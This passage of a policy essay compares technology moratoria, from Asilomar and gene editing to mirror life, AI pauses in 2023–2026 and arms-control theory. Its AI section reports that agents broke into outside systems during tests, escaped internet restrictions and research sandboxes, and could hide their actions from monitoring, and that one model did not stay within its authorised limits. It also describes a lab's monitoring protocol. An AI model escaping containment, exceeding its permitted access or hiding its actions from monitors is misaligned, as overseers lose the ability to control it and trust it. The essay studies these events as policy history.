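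Researchers complied less strictly once they had more to gain. In 1977 a group at the University of California, San Francisco, which was racing Harvard to copy the insulin gene, used carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. It later destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved version. The NIH guidelines bound only researchers with federal funding. Congress considered several bills to extend them to companies but passed none, though most companies promised to follow them anyway.

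All these conditions were present at once, so the case cannot show which of them mattered most.

### What Asilomar left out

The organisers limited the agenda to laboratory safety and left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering living things. Soviet scientists attended the meeting while their government was setting up Biopreparat, its secret biological weapons network. Inf'OGM (2025), a French group critical of genetic engineering, quotes a complaint that the participants ignored the possibility that this research would lead to re-engineering plants, animals and eventually people.

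Critics also objected to who attended. The people estimating the risks were largely the people who wanted to do the experiments, and the public had almost no say. This suited the scientists, some of whom hoped that regulating themselves would keep Congress from regulating them. But the narrow agenda is probably also why they could agree in four days. A meeting about weapons or human genetic engineering would have needed governments to take part and might have produced nothing.

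The anniversary meeting of February 2025 tried to correct some of this. About 300 people came, many of them young, and the programme included weapons, artificial intelligence and the release of engineered organisms, according to the Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference*. A scientist interviewed by Michigan Public (2025) had come to believe that researchers should not decide such things alone. He also found it hard to imagine another Asilomar, because the tools are now cheap and widely available. Inf'OGM adds that private companies, which had little role in 1975, now work throughout the field.

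### Edited embryos and the calls of 2015

The scientists at Asilomar had avoided the question of altering human beings, which later became practical with CRISPR. This method, developed by biologists in 2012, cuts DNA at a chosen place so that the cell's repairs change the gene there. An edit to a patient's blood cells dies with the patient, but an edit to an egg, sperm or early embryo is heritable, meaning that the resulting child can pass it on.

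In March 2015 Berg and David Baltimore, who had both attended Asilomar, joined Jennifer Doudna, one of CRISPR's inventors, and others in strongly discouraging any attempt to make edited babies while society discussed the matter. Other researchers wanted to stop even laboratory work on heritable edits. In October a UNESCO committee called for a halt to editing the human germline until there had been wider public debate, as UN News (2015) reported. An international summit that December concluded that it would be irresponsible to go ahead without evidence of safety and "broad societal consensus".

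None of these calls had an end date, and nobody was responsible for deciding when society had reached a consensus. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies made the message less clear by accepting that trials might one day be permissible for serious diseases, under strict conditions.

### He Jiankui

He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, seems to have taken that report as encouragement. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls, known as Lulu and Nana, whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. He had recruited couples in which the man carried the virus, but fertility clinics already had a safe way to keep it from reaching the child. The girls therefore ran the risks of editing for little benefit. His data suggested that he had not reproduced the natural mutation that protects some people.

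A third edited child was born in 2019. That December a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China already had rules against using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, but they carried no clear criminal penalty, and the act became a specific crime only in 2021. Foong (2025), in *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing*, summarises a talk by Stanford law professor Hank Greely, who said that He Jiankui had served his sentence and gone back to gene-editing research without government support.

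Several American scientists knew something of He Jiankui's plans. Some tried to dissuade him, but none warned the public. In 1974, a biologist who broke the pause would have lost the respect of nearly everyone who mattered to his career. He Jiankui, by contrast, expected fame, and he had a private source of money and patients who trusted him.

### The moratorium calls of 2019 and 2025

Four months after He's announcement, scientists from several countries, Berg among them, called for a moratorium on using heritable editing to make babies. Their statement, quoted in BioSpace's *Alliance for Regenerative Medicine Issues Guiding Ethical Principles for Gene Editing*, asked nations to "voluntarily commit" to approving no clinical use unless certain conditions were met. They suggested allowing no use at all for a fixed period, perhaps five years, after which each country could decide for itself.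 Governments never jointly adopted the scheme.

The same idea returned in May 2025, when three bodies that represent gene-therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year global moratorium. ISCT (2025), one of the three, argued that the procedure had not been shown to be safe, that few patients would need it and that there was no ethical agreement on it. These organisations had little to lose from a moratorium, because their members mostly treat people who are already ill, and another scandal over edited babies could damage that business. The statement has no legal force (BioNews, *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline*).

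In 2025, however, at least three American start-ups were working towards heritable editing. One, Preventive, raised about $30 million and promised to do only laboratory research until it could show that the procedure was safe. Another, Manhattan Genomics, had originally called itself the Manhattan Project. That November, ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) condemned "commercial efforts to normalize" heritable editing and called for enforceable global rules.

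### What the norm achieved

The norm against heritable editing did not stop He Jiankui, but it has probably stopped others. In 2019 Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, said he planned to edit embryos too. Russia's health ministry called this premature, and he is not known to have gone ahead. When the three organisations made their call in 2025, nobody was known to have repeated He's experiment, although thousands of laboratories could use CRISPR.

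National law accounts for some of this. The procedure is already banned in the United States, across Europe and in much of the rest of the world, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Gene Therapy Organizations Call for 10-Year Ban on Heritable Genome Editing*. The American ban depends on a clause in the federal budget that stops the drug regulator from considering applications, and Congress has to renew that clause each year. The scientists' calls helped make such laws easy to pass and keep.

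Low demand has helped at least as much. Most couples who carry a genetic disease can have a healthy child by testing embryos and choosing an unaffected one, so few need gene editing. The pause would face a harder test if companies could credibly offer parents taller or cleverer children. Clinics would then have wealthy customers and could look for a country without a ban.

### The warning about mirror life

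Many of life's molecules come in left- and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Living things use almost entirely one form of each: their proteins are left-handed, and the sugars in their DNA are right-handed. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms. None exists, but Glickstein (2026) estimates in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that creating one could become possible in 10 to 30 years.

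In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should make mirror bacteria. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have little defence against mirror bacteria. Most antibiotics would probably fail, and the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not recognise mirror ones. The scientists published a 299-page technical report with the article.

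The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that several of the scientists who called for a pause had previously seen a mirror organism as a long-term goal. The Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn* reports that Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped after considering the risks. People who abandon their own project are more convincing than critics who never wanted it, though giving this one up was easier because success was still at least a decade away.

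Even two microbiologists who have long defended experiments that can make viruses more dangerous concluded that making mirror organisms fails their own test for acceptable research. Wain-Hobson quotes their conclusion in *More tedium to call out*, where he complains about the pair.

### What funders and governments have done

Funders acted early. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation has said it will not support attempts to create mirror organisms, according to Hindustan Times' *'Mirror life'*. The article also mentions two American government grants linked to the subject in 2019. Britain's public research funder did much less, only adding mirror biology to its guidance on research open to misuse, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*.

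Participants at the 2025 Asilomar anniversary meeting signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research "convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers called the risks "extraordinarily high" and proposed a global forum to work out rules.

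The United States went furthest in July 2026. A footnote in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) places the creation of mirror organisms in a category that federal agencies may not fund. According to another footnote, stopping privately funded work in this category would require further legislation. Universities with federal life-science grants must report any such work each year, even if someone else funds it. A company that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight, with a warning that it may lose future grants if it refuses. In most cases, the policy does not restrict purely computational design. Agencies have until January 2027 to issue detailed guidance.

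No binding international ban exists. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert quoted in The Biologist, was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not imposed a moratorium immediately. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment recommended starting with a code of conduct and voluntary promises from scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for government action.

### Where to draw the line, and when to lift it

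Almost nobody defends making a mirror organism, but many scientists want to keep making mirror molecules. These are useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly and they tend not to provoke an immune response. The Straits Times article, by organisers of a September 2026 meeting on mirror life in Singapore, says scientists disagree about how far short of a living cell research should have to stop. A limit close to the finished organism would block almost no useful work, but it would leave little warning if somebody ignored it. An earlier limit would give more warning but block more medical research. The article suggests increasing scrutiny in steps as research gets closer to an organism, which resembles the graded precautions of 1975.

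Asilomar's other method would be hard to copy for mirror life. The NIH could relax its rules because scientists had tested a feared experiment in a secure laboratory and found it harmless, but nobody can fully test how a mirror bacterium would behave without making one. Studying how immune systems respond to mirror molecules may change estimates of the risk, but a moratorium that waits for convincing proof of safety could easily become permanent. That may be acceptable, since the organism would offer little benefit.

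Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, reject managed adaptation for mirror life because harm might be impossible to prevent once a single organism existed. They want the United States to work openly with China and to promise not to develop mirror life even if it suspects another country of doing so. Truman refused to accept the risk that a rival would build the hydrogen bomb first. But unlike a hydrogen bomb, which mainly threatened the other side, a mirror bacterium could infect the country that made it, so a government that believes the warning has no reason to want one first. The promise doesn't address people who disbelieve the warning. Kalra and colleagues think some scientists may doubt the danger or believe they can contain it, and a government might imagine it could control mirror life as a weapon.

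## Attempts to pause AI, 2023–2026

Biologists agreed to their pauses when the research earned little or no money. AI researchers first called for a similar pause in March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. By then, several large companies were competing to sell the technology.

### The letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and has collected more than 31,000 signatures. Its signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover every developer working at that level. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. The organisers explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) that they were not asking anyone to stop other AI research or withdraw products already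 on sale. In the institute's newsletter that week, *Pause Giant AI Experiments!*, Akhil (2023) recommended the Franck Report and Szilard's petition as relevant to the present, although neither had changed what the US government did with the bomb.

No company is known to have paused because of the letter, and no government imposed a moratorium. Google said in May 2023 that it was training Gemini, a rival to GPT-4. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, was setting up his own AI company. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in April that his company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he was describing its existing plans and thought the letter lacked technical detail.

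The letter did not explain how anyone could verify a pause. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or the computing power used to train it, so outsiders could not have told which new systems were over the limit.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has since argued that the models of 2023 were too weak to act coherently on their own or to carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. That is a reasonable defence of not pausing, but it does not address the signatories' main worry, the systems that would come next.

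### A proposed prohibition and a withdrawn pledge

In October 2025 the institute organised a shorter and more ambitious statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

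The statement had the same weakness as the 2015 calls on gene editing, since nobody was responsible for deciding when its conditions had been met. It also didn't restrict existing models. A company could accept the statement in principle and keep training larger models, because nobody knows in advance which training run would produce a superintelligence. No major government has adopted the prohibition.

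Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to stop developing more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that dropped this pledge. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The old pledge is not known to have caused a halt, so it is hard to say how much dropping it matters. But the new condition makes a pause least likely when the race is closest, which is probably when companies are most tempted to neglect safety.

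### "Pacing the Frontier"

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier".

*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the workers signed an open letter asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued, in part, that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, which could make progress much faster. Willison (2026) counts 1,324 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In *Frontier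 Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi calls the letter the most important in years and notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

The signatories of the 2023 letter had asked for a verifiable pause without a way to verify it. The employees wanted to develop verification methods first, and they wanted an international effort, which only governments could organise. Their request was much easier to support than an immediate halt, because a company could endorse it without stopping training.

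Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. They might all be safer if they all slowed down, but each has a reason to continue if it expects the others to. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public, so a delay could be expensive. Altman nevertheless told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare.

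### What OpenAI stopped in July and August

By then OpenAI had stopped some of its own work. Immediately after the July incident, it stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a post OpenAI published on 18 August, explains that the company fairly quickly restored a more restricted way of running code. It then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one to decide which could resume.

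OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and a program adjusts the model's weights to make successful behaviour more likely. This usually follows initial training on stored text, which OpenAI did not mention pausing.

OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer, until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The August post calls this run "planned", while the September one says the company "restarted" it, so it is unclear whether the run had already begun. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued during the hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also describes the halt as limited to some aspects of training. On 1 September OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

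The July incident was only one reason for these measures. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. OpenAI's safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, define a model at this level as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House about the delay.

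OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September and began releasing Astra that week. At first, it limited the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

Forkast, a trade publication, called the August halt the first time a frontier laboratory had stopped its largest training effort over safety concerns. That may well be true, but Forkast also wrote that OpenAI had established Astra's critical rating on 7 August. OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out that rating.

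OpenAI's checks on its own work are quite demanding, but the people who can stop a run all work for the company. Software monitors its most capable models when they use tools during reinforcement learning and evaluations, and alerts staff to suspicious behaviour. If an alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it watches. The company said it intended to involve outside organisations, but did not name one that could confirm a run had stopped or object to its restarting.

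### Anthropic's narrower halt

Anthropic initially said, in mid-August, that a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Altman, by contrast, said that OpenAI had always promised to act if its models' capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment" (alignment is the work of making AI behave as its developers intend).

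In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic disclosed that it too had stopped some work. It had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, in which models practise tasks, for several weeks. It did not halt all training. As with OpenAI, the public had to rely mainly on the company's own account.

In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in early September, the signatories asked all frontier laboratories to negotiate a joint framework for pacing their work, with independent third parties to verify it. They still wanted governments to act, but expected AI to advance faster than legislation.

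### Amodei's essay and the replies

On 12 September, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He argued that AI was advancing too quickly for researchers to keep it safe, citing the July incident and early signs that AI was helping to improve itself. He proposed three steps: companies would give outside evaluators access comparable to an employee's, companies would coordinate the pace of their work, and governments would cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally.

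Amodei thought progress could still look fast, provided companies used any time they gained to strengthen safeguards and allow independent oversight. Mint's *Viral* points out that he was not asking for a full stop or a moratorium on training. This makes the essay closer to managed adaptation than to the 2023 letter, although the second step could still lead to real delays.

Altman and Musk backed Amodei the same day, according to Murphy's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (2026). Altman promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right". The Indian Express's *Should frontier AI development slow down?* lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among those who agreed that development should slow.

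Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, supported independent auditors and wanted mechanisms "to make this more than just talk". He also wanted open models to thrive and did not want a handful of companies to control the frontier. The investor David Sacks questioned Amodei's motives. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

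Competition law complicates the second step, because rivals who agree to delay their products may be breaking antitrust rules against jointly restricting supply. Amodei therefore wanted the government to grant a waiver. Altman replied on 13 September that companies need not wait for a waiver or legislation before giving the public more reason for confidence. He was right about evaluators, since a company can admit them on its own. His answer is less convincing for a joint limit on training, which would require rivals to agree.

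### OpenAI's second pause

Later that month OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent got around its internet restrictions. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026) quotes a report that the company then decided to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. (Inference means running a trained model.) The pause would last until OpenAI had confirmed that it had closed the gap and had done more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI also decided never to resume training the model involved.

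*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, describes this simply as a pause in training the latest models. OpenAI's wording may have been narrower. If "with tool-use" applied to training as well as inference, OpenAI could have continued the first stage of training, which uses stored text.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that it restarted reinforcement learning and internal inference 11 days after the pause began. The 11 days run from the incident on 20 September, but most of the work may have stopped for less time, because OpenAI stopped the affected run first and decided on the wider pause afterwards.

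The pause led OpenAI to make specific repairs. Before restarting, the company had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. They found several ways out, including previously unknown flaws in widely used software. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened network security and barred internet access during training.

The public learned of the restart only on 23 October, more than three weeks later, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had published the results of a pilot review of OpenAI's internal system. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all that affected its production safeguards, but METR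 and Redwood had not verified this. Outsiders could examine some of the company's defences but did not control when training restarted.

According to Reuters, the *Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September that OpenAI was also shelving the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. The decision restricted public use of one model and does not count as another halt in development.

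### Trump, the accord and Congress

After OpenAI's second pause, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes." He said people who wanted to slow the industry were trying to stop progress while the country was ahead of China.

On 29 September he signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is not legally enforceable, does not limit training and does not commit the companies to a pause, though outside auditors could eventually make a pause easier to verify.

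Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a bill that would limit computing capacity by freezing the construction of data centres. Enforcing it would not require judging which models are dangerous, and large data centres are difficult to hide while they are being built. But companies could still train new models in the centres they already have, so a freeze would take time to slow development.

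*AI's economic reckoning*, a policy newsletter, describes Democrats' disagreement about such a freeze. The party's senior member on the House Energy and Commerce Committee called for one at a hearing in June. Moderates such as Josh Gottheimer want to keep building to stay ahead of China. Many senior Democrats privately prefer to wait until the next Congress to propose legislation on frontier AI, because they expect to control the House by then.

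In November, after Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned about losing control of superintelligence, Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency, and ban artificial superintelligence". Neither she nor the supporters of a construction freeze have succeeded so far.

### What the US–China talks produced

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

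Before travelling to China in November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and set up a direct line for the two countries to report serious incidents to each other (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). It was never meant to negotiate a pause.

The two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi asked for closer coordination to prevent security risks and keep AI "under human control", according to Chinese state media quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump told the other leaders at the summit that he opposed any global regulation that would control or stifle the technology, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) and other outlets reported. Veja's *O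 pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* noted that day that officials had not yet settled how the incident channel would work.

The clearest result came from Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this. Bessent's summary was also ambiguous. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The second version could exclude a drone that chooses a single target, the kind of weapon diplomats had been debating in Geneva that week. Neither version restricts the training of more capable models.

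Bessent treated competition as a separate matter. "We must stay ahead," he said in an interview quoted in Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), arguing that the best defence against Chinese models was for American laboratories to remain at the frontier. After the summit, Trump said that both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if regulation would destroy trillions of dollars of value. His tone, at least, had softened a little since September. Still, an incident channel and an unwritten understanding about weapons fall far short of an agreement to slow down.

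### The results so far

Public appeals have not yet stopped the development of frontier AI anywhere, but some companies have paused parts of their own work. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, kept its largest run paused until 28 August, and paused a wider range of work for up to 11 days in September. Anthropic paused some training environments for several weeks. The companies did not agree to stop together, and rivals were free to continue.

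Unlike the halts, American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China are intended to limit the spread of AI, although VOA notes that the government licenses some sales, including Nvidia's H200 processors. The restrictions are meant to preserve an American lead and do not require American companies to slow down.

Companies did somewhat more to limit use. OpenAI restricted access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, while people kept using the models already on sale.

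All the known training halts were brief, but that doesn't make them failures, because the companies had meant them to be temporary. Like the biologists of 1974, OpenAI stopped to improve its precautions. It also decided by itself when those precautions were good enough, and competitors asked to stop at the same time would have had little reason to rely on that judgment. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September could help, but only if they can see when training stops and restarts and are free to tell the other companies.

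## What separated the controls that worked from those that failed

The tables below compare the seven cases, first by what happened and then by the conditions that might explain it.

| Case | Development stopped? | Spread limited? | Use limited? | For how long? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunpowder weapons | Europe: no. Japan: nearly | Europe: no. Japan: partly | Europe: barely. Japan: largely | Japan: about 200 years |
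| Atomic and hydrogen bombs, 1939–1952 | No | Secrecy may have delayed some rivals | No | No halt began |
| Nuclear test bans and non-proliferation | No, but full-scale tests paused in 1958–1961 and are now rare | Largely: nine nuclear states | Not by these treaties, though no attack since 1945 | Test pause: almost three years. NPT: since 1970 |
| Poison gas and biological weapons | Gas: late, in most states. Germs: in the US but not the Soviet Union | Partly | Mostly, with grave exceptions | Use: since 1925, with breaches. Possession: since 1975 (germs) and 1997 (gas) |
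| Landmines, blinding lasers, autonomous weapons | Mines: in many states. Lasers: partly. Autonomous weapons: no | Mines and lasers: yes. Autonomous weapons: no | Mines: partly. Lasers: yes. Autonomous weapons: no | Mines: since 1999, but five states have left. Lasers: since 1995 |
| Scientists' pauses | Gene splicing: some experiments. Mirror life: so far | Gene splicing: no | Heritable editing: three known births | Gene splicing: seven months. The others continue |
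| AI pauses, 2023–2026 | Parts of two companies' work | Not by the pauses | Slightly | 11 days to several weeks |

| Case | Value to those asked to stop | Capable actors | Distinguishability | Verification | Visible harm | Who enforced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunpowder weapons | Europe: high. Japan at peace: low | Many | Low: hunters and soldiers used similar guns | Japan: surveys and inspections | Yes | Japan: the shogunate |
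| Atomic and hydrogen bombs | Very high | Few | Plants: low. Large tests: high | None agreed | Only after August 1945 | Nobody |
| Test bans and non-proliferation | High, but less for protected allies | Few at first, then dozens | Tests in the air: high. Civilian plants: low | Remote sensors, IAEA inspections | Yes | Mostly the great powers |
| Gas and biological weapons | Low for most great powers | Many | Low | Gas: inspections since 1997. Germs: none | Gas: yes. Germs: little | Fear of retaliation, then other members |
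| Mines, lasers, autonomous weapons | Mines: moderate. Lasers: low. Autonomous weapons: high | Mines: dozens. Others: fewer | Mines and lasers: fairly high. Autonomous weapons: low | Mines: reports. Others: none | Mines: yes. Others: little | Member states, with publicity from campaigners |
| Scientists' pauses | Mostly low at the time | Gene splicing: few. Editing: thousands of laboratories | Low from outside a laboratory | None | Little or none | Colleagues and funders, then national law |
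| AI pauses | Very high | A few companies | Low | Mostly companies' own accounts | Some, in 2026 | The companies |

Several rows combine episodes that went differently, so many of the entries are rough judgments.

The technology's value to the people asked to stop fits the results better than any other column in the table. Blinding lasers, gas and mirror life offered little to most of those who gave them up. Nobody in the table permanently gave up a technology they considered essential while a rival was free to use it. Non-proliferation comes closest to an exception, because nearly every country goes without nuclear weapons, the most powerful weapons there are. But many of those countries had a nuclear-armed protector or doubted that they needed a bomb.

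The other columns are less reliable guides. Only a few states could have built a hydrogen bomb in 1950, yet they went ahead. Many states could make poison gas, yet armies mostly avoided using it for decades before there were any inspectors. A ban on using a weapon needs less checking than a ban on having it, because victims notice when it is used. Visible harm came before some of the successes, but the Baruch Plan failed only months after Hiroshima. In most cases the parties had to enforce the rules on themselves or on one another. The Tokugawa shoguns, who could punish almost anyone in Japan who had a gun, kept their controls in place longest.

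Seven cases are too few to show how much each of the six conditions contributed, particularly since the conditions tend to occur together. For example, a weapon that no government wants is also easier to inspect, because governments have little reason to hide it. Arms control theorists try to explain how the conditions combine.

### Desirability and feasibility

Scharre and Lamberth (2022) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* that control has the best chance when it is both desirable and feasible. Desirability depends on how a weapon's military value compares with how horrible people think it is, because of the injuries it causes, the civilians it kills or the instability it creates. Feasibility depends on how many states have to take part and whether they can agree on a clear line, keep to it and see whether others do.

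Military value matters most in this theory. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than gas, but the states that have them keep them because nothing else serves the same purpose. Clarity matters too. Complete bans have generally lasted better than rules that permit a weapon in some circumstances, such as the early limits on submarines and bombing, which collapsed in wartime. An agreement's legal status seems to make little difference. During the First World War, no treaty required Germany to withdraw its saw-backed bayonet, but it did so after reports that enemy soldiers were torturing and killing Germans they caught with one.

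Blinding lasers fit the theory well because they were horrifying, easy to define and of little use to armies. Biological weapons fit less well. Most governments found them horrible, and the ban was simple and complete, but the Soviet Union secretly kept making them. Scharre and Lamberth still rate the Biological Weapons Convention "generally successful, with some exceptions".

The theory can explain the Soviet programme by saying that Moscow valued the weapons more than Washington did and that nobody could check on Moscow, which is probably true. But if we judge how much a government values a weapon only by whether it gives the weapon up, the theory will predict very few results, even though it can explain all of them afterwards.

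Desirability and feasibility can also change after an agreement is signed, so an agreement that works for decades can still fail as a permanent ban. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles (the INF Treaty) worked during the Cold War and later collapsed. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, lists it among several abandoned treaties that had made East-West relations more predictable.

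### Why states refuse inspections

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why governments seldom agree to limit their weapons when arming is so expensive. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on armed forces in 2016. In principle, rivals could agree to the settlement that an arms race would lead to and save the money.

A government could prove its compliance by letting inspectors go wherever they liked. Coe and Vaynman think governments refuse because the inspectors would also learn things that could help an attacker, as Stalin feared in 1946. The usual explanation for failed controls, that each side fears the other will cheat, doesn't account for this refusal.

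In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may secretly arm, and the other can respond by arming or attacking. For an agreement to hold, monitoring must catch cheating reliably enough to deter it, but must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better to break the agreement and exploit what it has learned. No agreement is possible if deterring cheating takes more monitoring than the monitored state can safely allow. If monitoring revealed only whether the other side was complying, there would always be an agreement that both sides preferred to an arms race, however tempting it was to cheat. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results hold when both sides can arm.

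The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s fit the theory. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them. The great powers agreed to limit them without inspections. They failed to agree on limits for aircraft and armies. Those limits would have required inspectors, because civilian factories could quickly switch to making bombers and conscription could quickly fill an army. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would reveal how few military supplies it had, which the head of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

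Iraq in the 1990s shows how the same problem can lead to war. By 1996 it had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, but it still obstructed inspectors. They wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office responsible for hiding the weapons programmes. That office also protected Saddam, and the CIA, which was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, had already used inspection teams to gather intelligence. American officials mostly took his resistance as evidence that he still had something to hide.

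A better inspection method can sometimes make inspections acceptable to both sides. In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting inspectors search anywhere, at any time, for intermediate-range missiles, then decided it could not accept such searches itself. The INF Treaty instead gave inspectors regular access to one missile factory on each side. A sensor showed whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones.

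The Ottawa Treaty on landmines is harder to explain this way. Its members destroyed millions of mines without an international inspectorate, although a country could easily hide some. Coe and Vaynman deliberately leave out states that would not arm even without an agreement. Most of the treaty's members probably belonged to that group when they joined, as the United States did when it gave up biological weapons in 1969. The theory explains why rivals rarely limit weapons they want, but much of the restraint in the tables involved weapons that governments did not want very much.

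It also leaves out a good deal of politics. The Soviet Union accepted the INF inspections partly because its leaders had concluded that the armed forces were mainly trying to hide waste and incompetence. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman argues that leadership changes and social unrest can make agreements possible, even when the weapons are no easier to inspect, because a rival becomes less sure how the other government will behave.

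### How civilian uses make agreements harder

Inspection is particularly difficult for dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Nearly all technology is dual use to some extent, so the label doesn't explain much on its own. A more precise theory looks at how easily military and civilian versions can be told apart (distinguishability) and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology (integration).

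When distinguishability is low, outsiders need to look more closely to catch cheating, and when integration is high, that closer look reveals more secrets about other weapons and industries. The prospects for control are worst when both problems occur together, but negotiators can often work around one alone.

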